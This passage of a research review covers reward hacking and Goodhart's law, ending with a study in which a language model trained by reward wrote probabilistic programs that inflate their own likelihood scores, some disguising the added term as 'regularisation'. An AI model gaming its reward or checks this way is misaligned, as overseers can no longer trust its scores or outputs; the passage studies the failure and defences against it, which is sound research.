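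Another reader expected the rule to stop training too soon to be useful. Suppose an agent learns to play a Mario game with a proxy that rewards moving right. At first, moving right makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit than pressing buttons at random would. A reward for falling into pits therefore rises at the start of training, then falls once Mario learns to jump. If the rule must also keep that reward from falling, training has to stop before Mario clears the first obstacle.

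A third commenter answered that the rule only has to protect rewards within θ of the proxy, not every reward that rises at first, and that a small enough θ excludes a reward for falling into pits. The commenter added that the objection is based on small changes to the policy, whereas the paper uses directions in Ω, which account for everything that happens later in the game.

The answer is right about the theorem, but it depends on a small θ, and the commenter was unimpressed by the existing ideas for getting one. The experiment also gives the objection some support, because the average loss was highest in Cliff, the environment most like the Mario game, even though the team knew the exact angle.

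## What have later studies added, including his own on language models?

Several later papers consider what a designer can do when she knows the proxy's error only for behaviour she has already seen. Karwowski's next study of reward hacking instead restricts the language in which a model writes its answers, so that one kind of error can't occur.

### Work by other researchers

Joar Skalse, who mentored the Goodhart project, set out a wider research programme in 2025 in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. He asks how to measure the difference between two reward functions, what happens when a system optimises the wrong one, and which methods of learning a reward from data are reliable. He lists Goodhart's law among the failures that a finished theory should characterise. Finally, he asks how to optimise a reward safely given a bound on its error, and the stopping rule is one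 answer.

Skalse thinks the Goodhart paper satisfactorily explains the curves that Gao and colleagues found in language models. This goes further than the evidence, since the paper's experiments used only small MDPs. He also thinks much of the subject remains open. Nearly all of his results assume a single agent that can see the full state of its environment. The projected angle compares two rewards across all policies, and he suggests that a less demanding measure might compare only their best policies. He would like training methods designed around the errors that reward learning actually produces. He notes that although two random rewards are nearly perpendicular in a large environment, this does not prove that optimising one is usually disastrous for the other.

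In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Skalse and colleagues proved that a learned reward with a sufficiently small average error on the training data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error there are data distributions for which the guarantee fails. For example, if the data for the snake bounty include farming on one day in 100, the bounty's average error is only 0.02, yet the policy that maximises it farms every day and earns nothing of true value. An average error below 0.01 would prevent a learned reward from ranking farming above hunting, but if farming occurs on only one day in 10,000, the error has to be below 0.0001. The problem persists under the penalties that developers commonly use to keep a trained model close to its original version.

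The usual penalty for language models is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its effectiveness depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential function. A model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence by very occasionally producing extreme outputs. Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds t is 1/t². Raising the chance of exceeding a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

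When the extreme values are errors, the proxy can rise very high while the true reward stays near its original level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These models therefore seem safe from this failure, but the result for light-tailed errors may not apply to them, because real errors are probably not independent of quality.

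In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require a proxy to correlate with the true reward only on the states and actions that an existing "base" policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars stuck behind them never arrive.

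Their remedy is to maximise

J₁(π) − σ√(1 − r²) · √χ²

where J₁ is now the average proxy reward per step, r is the correlation, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The last term, χ², measures how far the occupancy measure has moved. To calculate it, take the share of time that the new policy spends on each state and action, square it, divide by the base policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1. Any policy that beats the base policy on this formula also earns more true reward.

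In the snake example, suppose people hunt on 50% of days, idle on 49% and farm on 1%. The correlation between the bounty and the true reward is then 0.92, although the projected angle, which doesn't depend on how rare farming is, is 90°. The policy that maximises the bounty alone farms every day. With the penalty, the best policy hunts on about 92% of days and farms on 8%, which raises the true reward from 0.50 to 0.92. The designer can therefore use a correlation measured on familiar behaviour, but the penalty is large for any unfamiliar behaviour, even if it would be an improvement.

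Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy scored −72.6 and training on the proxy alone gave −599 (all scores in thousands). A KL penalty on action probabilities, the kind used for language models, gave −73.4, while the χ² penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Both penalty results use the best penalty strength, which a designer could not identify without measuring the true reward.

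Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across all rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy. They build on the work of Laidlaw and colleagues, but their formula has the same form as Proposition 4 of the Goodhart paper. This correlation is the cosine of an angle θ, measured with each state and action weighted by how often the base policy visits it. Dividing their formula by r gives the gain along the proxy minus tan θ times the movement at right angles to it. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all their environments.

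### When a program's probabilities do not add up

In *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*, Karwowski and colleagues study language models that write probabilistic programs to explain data. Such a program can sample an unknown quantity from a distribution. It can also observe a data point, which multiplies the program's likelihood by the probability it gave that point. Most probabilistic programming languages also have a "score" instruction, which multiplies the likelihood by any number the programmer chooses. The model's reward is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the program gives the whole data set after averaging over the unknown quantities.

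This reward is sensible among ordinary programs. For three coin flips, a program that assumes a fair coin gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8. A program that treats every bias of the coin as equally likely gives three heads a probability of 1/4 and each mixed sequence 1/12. The second program scores better than the first on three heads and worse on a mixed sequence.

The comparison is fair because each program's probabilities add up to one, so a program can raise the probability of one sequence only by lowering that of others. A program that breaks this rule can raise its score on every sequence at once. The four programs in the table all assume a fair coin, though the third never uses the flips.

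| Program | Likelihood of each sequence | Log score | Total over eight sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes each flip once | 1/8 | −2.08 | 1 |
| Also adds 5 to its log score | 18.6 | 2.92 | 148 |
| Never observes the flips | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Observes each flip twice | 1/64 | −4.16 | 1/8 |

The paper defines a program as likelihood hacking if this total (an integral for continuous data) differs from one for at least one setting of the program's inputs. The definition therefore also covers programs that break the rule without increasing the likelihood, such as the last one in the table. With continuous data, double counting can increase the likelihood because a probability density may be greater than 1.

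Karwowski and colleagues class this failure as "extremal" Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant for a proxy that tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not in the unusual conditions that optimisation reaches. Here, the ordinary conditions are programs written by human statisticians, who have no reason to inflate their own scores. In the new study, the researchers tracked the score and the invalid programs during training, but not how well the model's programs fit the data, so it remains unclear whether Goodharting in the sense of the 2024 paper occurred.

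### What the models wrote

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming. For each prompt, they drew a coin's bias at random, flipped the coin three times and rewarded each program by its estimated log marginal likelihood on those flips, capping the reward at 20. Two runs lasted 29 and 28 steps, and the team requested 800 programs at each step.

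Every five steps, the team took between five and ten programs and added up each program's likelihoods over all eight sequences. By step 5, they had found one invalid program among the eight they checked in each run. Over all of training, 4.6% of the programs that executed in the first run and 3.6% in the second contained `pm.Potential`, PyMC's instruction for adding to the score. These percentages include every program that used the instruction, whether or not it was confirmed as a hack.

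A positive reward is stronger evidence of hacking, because no properly normalised program can score above 0 on coin flips. Only 64 programs in the first run and 42 in the second scored above 0, about 0.3% of the valid ones. The team audited these and two more from interrupted steps, judged 86 to be hacks or probable hacks, and could not settle the other 22. All programs with rewards above 3 added to their own score. One added a constant 9.21, which multiplies the likelihood of every sequence by about 10,000. Others labelled the extra term "regularisation", a standard name for a legitimate modelling device. The label could mislead a human reviewer, but it is weak evidence of intent to deceive, since human programmers often use it too.

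The experiment shows that such programs appear early, but it gives less evidence about whether training causes them. The instructions to the model listed `pm.Potential` among the permitted tools. One of the catalogued exploits, with a reward of 7.62, dates from step 0, apparently before the first update. For comparison, the team sampled 1,400 programs from seven untrained models and flagged 0.8% of the programs, but Qwen3-4B was not among the seven models.

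Appendix E of the paper describes a harder test, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote regression models in Stan, another widely used language. During 200 training steps, the model produced some extreme hacks. One program added its squared prediction errors to the score, so worse predictions scored higher. It scored 1,842, against an average of about −3. However, training did not reliably make hacks more common. The estimated trend was upward, but its 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.14. The model's output also became so repetitive that only about 5% of its programs were distinct, which Karwowski and colleagues blame for the slow progress. Some of the hacks may have come from the prompts. One prompt recommended a "compact high-score pattern" and illustrated it with a program that counts the data twice, much like a hack the model later produced.

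### A language that rules out the hack

The team's solution is a small language with three restrictions:

- A program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it. After that, the value may be used freely.
- There is no score instruction.
- A program may observe data only under a proper distribution, whose probabilities add up to one. It may mix two distributions with weights that sum to one, but may not simply add them together.

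Two coin flips show why these rules are enough. The program has to give probabilities for the first flip before it can use the result, and these add up to one. It may then use the first result to predict the second, and for each first result the probabilities of the second also add up to one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each of the four possible sequences and adding the products therefore gives one. The proof extends this argument to every construct in the language. Without the first rule, a program could read the flips, choose for each one a coin certain to produce that result, and so give every sequence a likelihood of 1, for a total of four.

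For programs that obey the rules, the average score on new data equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the program's, so a higher expected score always means a better fit by this measure. The result removes one source of error from the proxy, so the designer does not have to estimate that error. It does not prevent overfitting when the reward comes from the training data, and it does not cover numerical faults such as overflow.

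Real languages are harder to restrict, so the team built two checkers that approximate the rules. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before it runs. It rejected all 20 exploits in a set chosen from the highest-scoring programs. Score-adding terms dominate in those programs, so banning `pm.Potential` was enough to catch them. SafePyMC also accepted one honest program, but a single case is almost no evidence about false alarms. The checker can't be complete, because Python code can alter a model while it runs.

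SafeStan checks Stan programs, whose stricter syntax allows stronger guarantees. In a 12-step training trial, the team translated PyMC programs into Stan and penalised those that failed a lightweight version of the check. They did not enable the full compiler check. Only eight of 4,800 programs were penalised, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`.

There is some evidence that penalties reduce hacking during training. In exact checks, 11 of 961 sampled programs were invalid in six runs without a checker, compared with none of 638 in three runs with one. One of those three runs used a language model as the judge instead of SafeStan. The difference is encouraging, but programs from the same run are not independent, and only three runs used a checker. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Karwowski and colleagues say that SafeStan "suppresses" likelihood hacking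 under optimisation pressure. In the latest version of the paper, they claim only that the checkers rejected every kind of exploit they had discovered, which fits the evidence better.

The restrictions also exclude many legitimate models. The team collected 1,163 existing Stan models and had a language model try to translate each into SafeStan. They found that 62% were compatible, 315 without changes and 406 after minor rewriting, and ran the original and translated versions to confirm that the results matched. The compatibility rate depends on which models are included, since one statistician's case studies made up about a quarter of the collection and were 88% compatible, compared with 53% for the rest.

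The most common obstacle was the use of improper priors, which are starting distributions whose total probability is infinite. Replacing these with very wide proper priors and adding a built-in way to mix distributions would raise the share of compatible models to a projected 79.5%. Many of the remaining models calculate their likelihoods by hand, and score terms can also encode expert knowledge. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the restrictions for programs written under optimisation pressure, but consider them unnecessarily strict for trusted human modellers.
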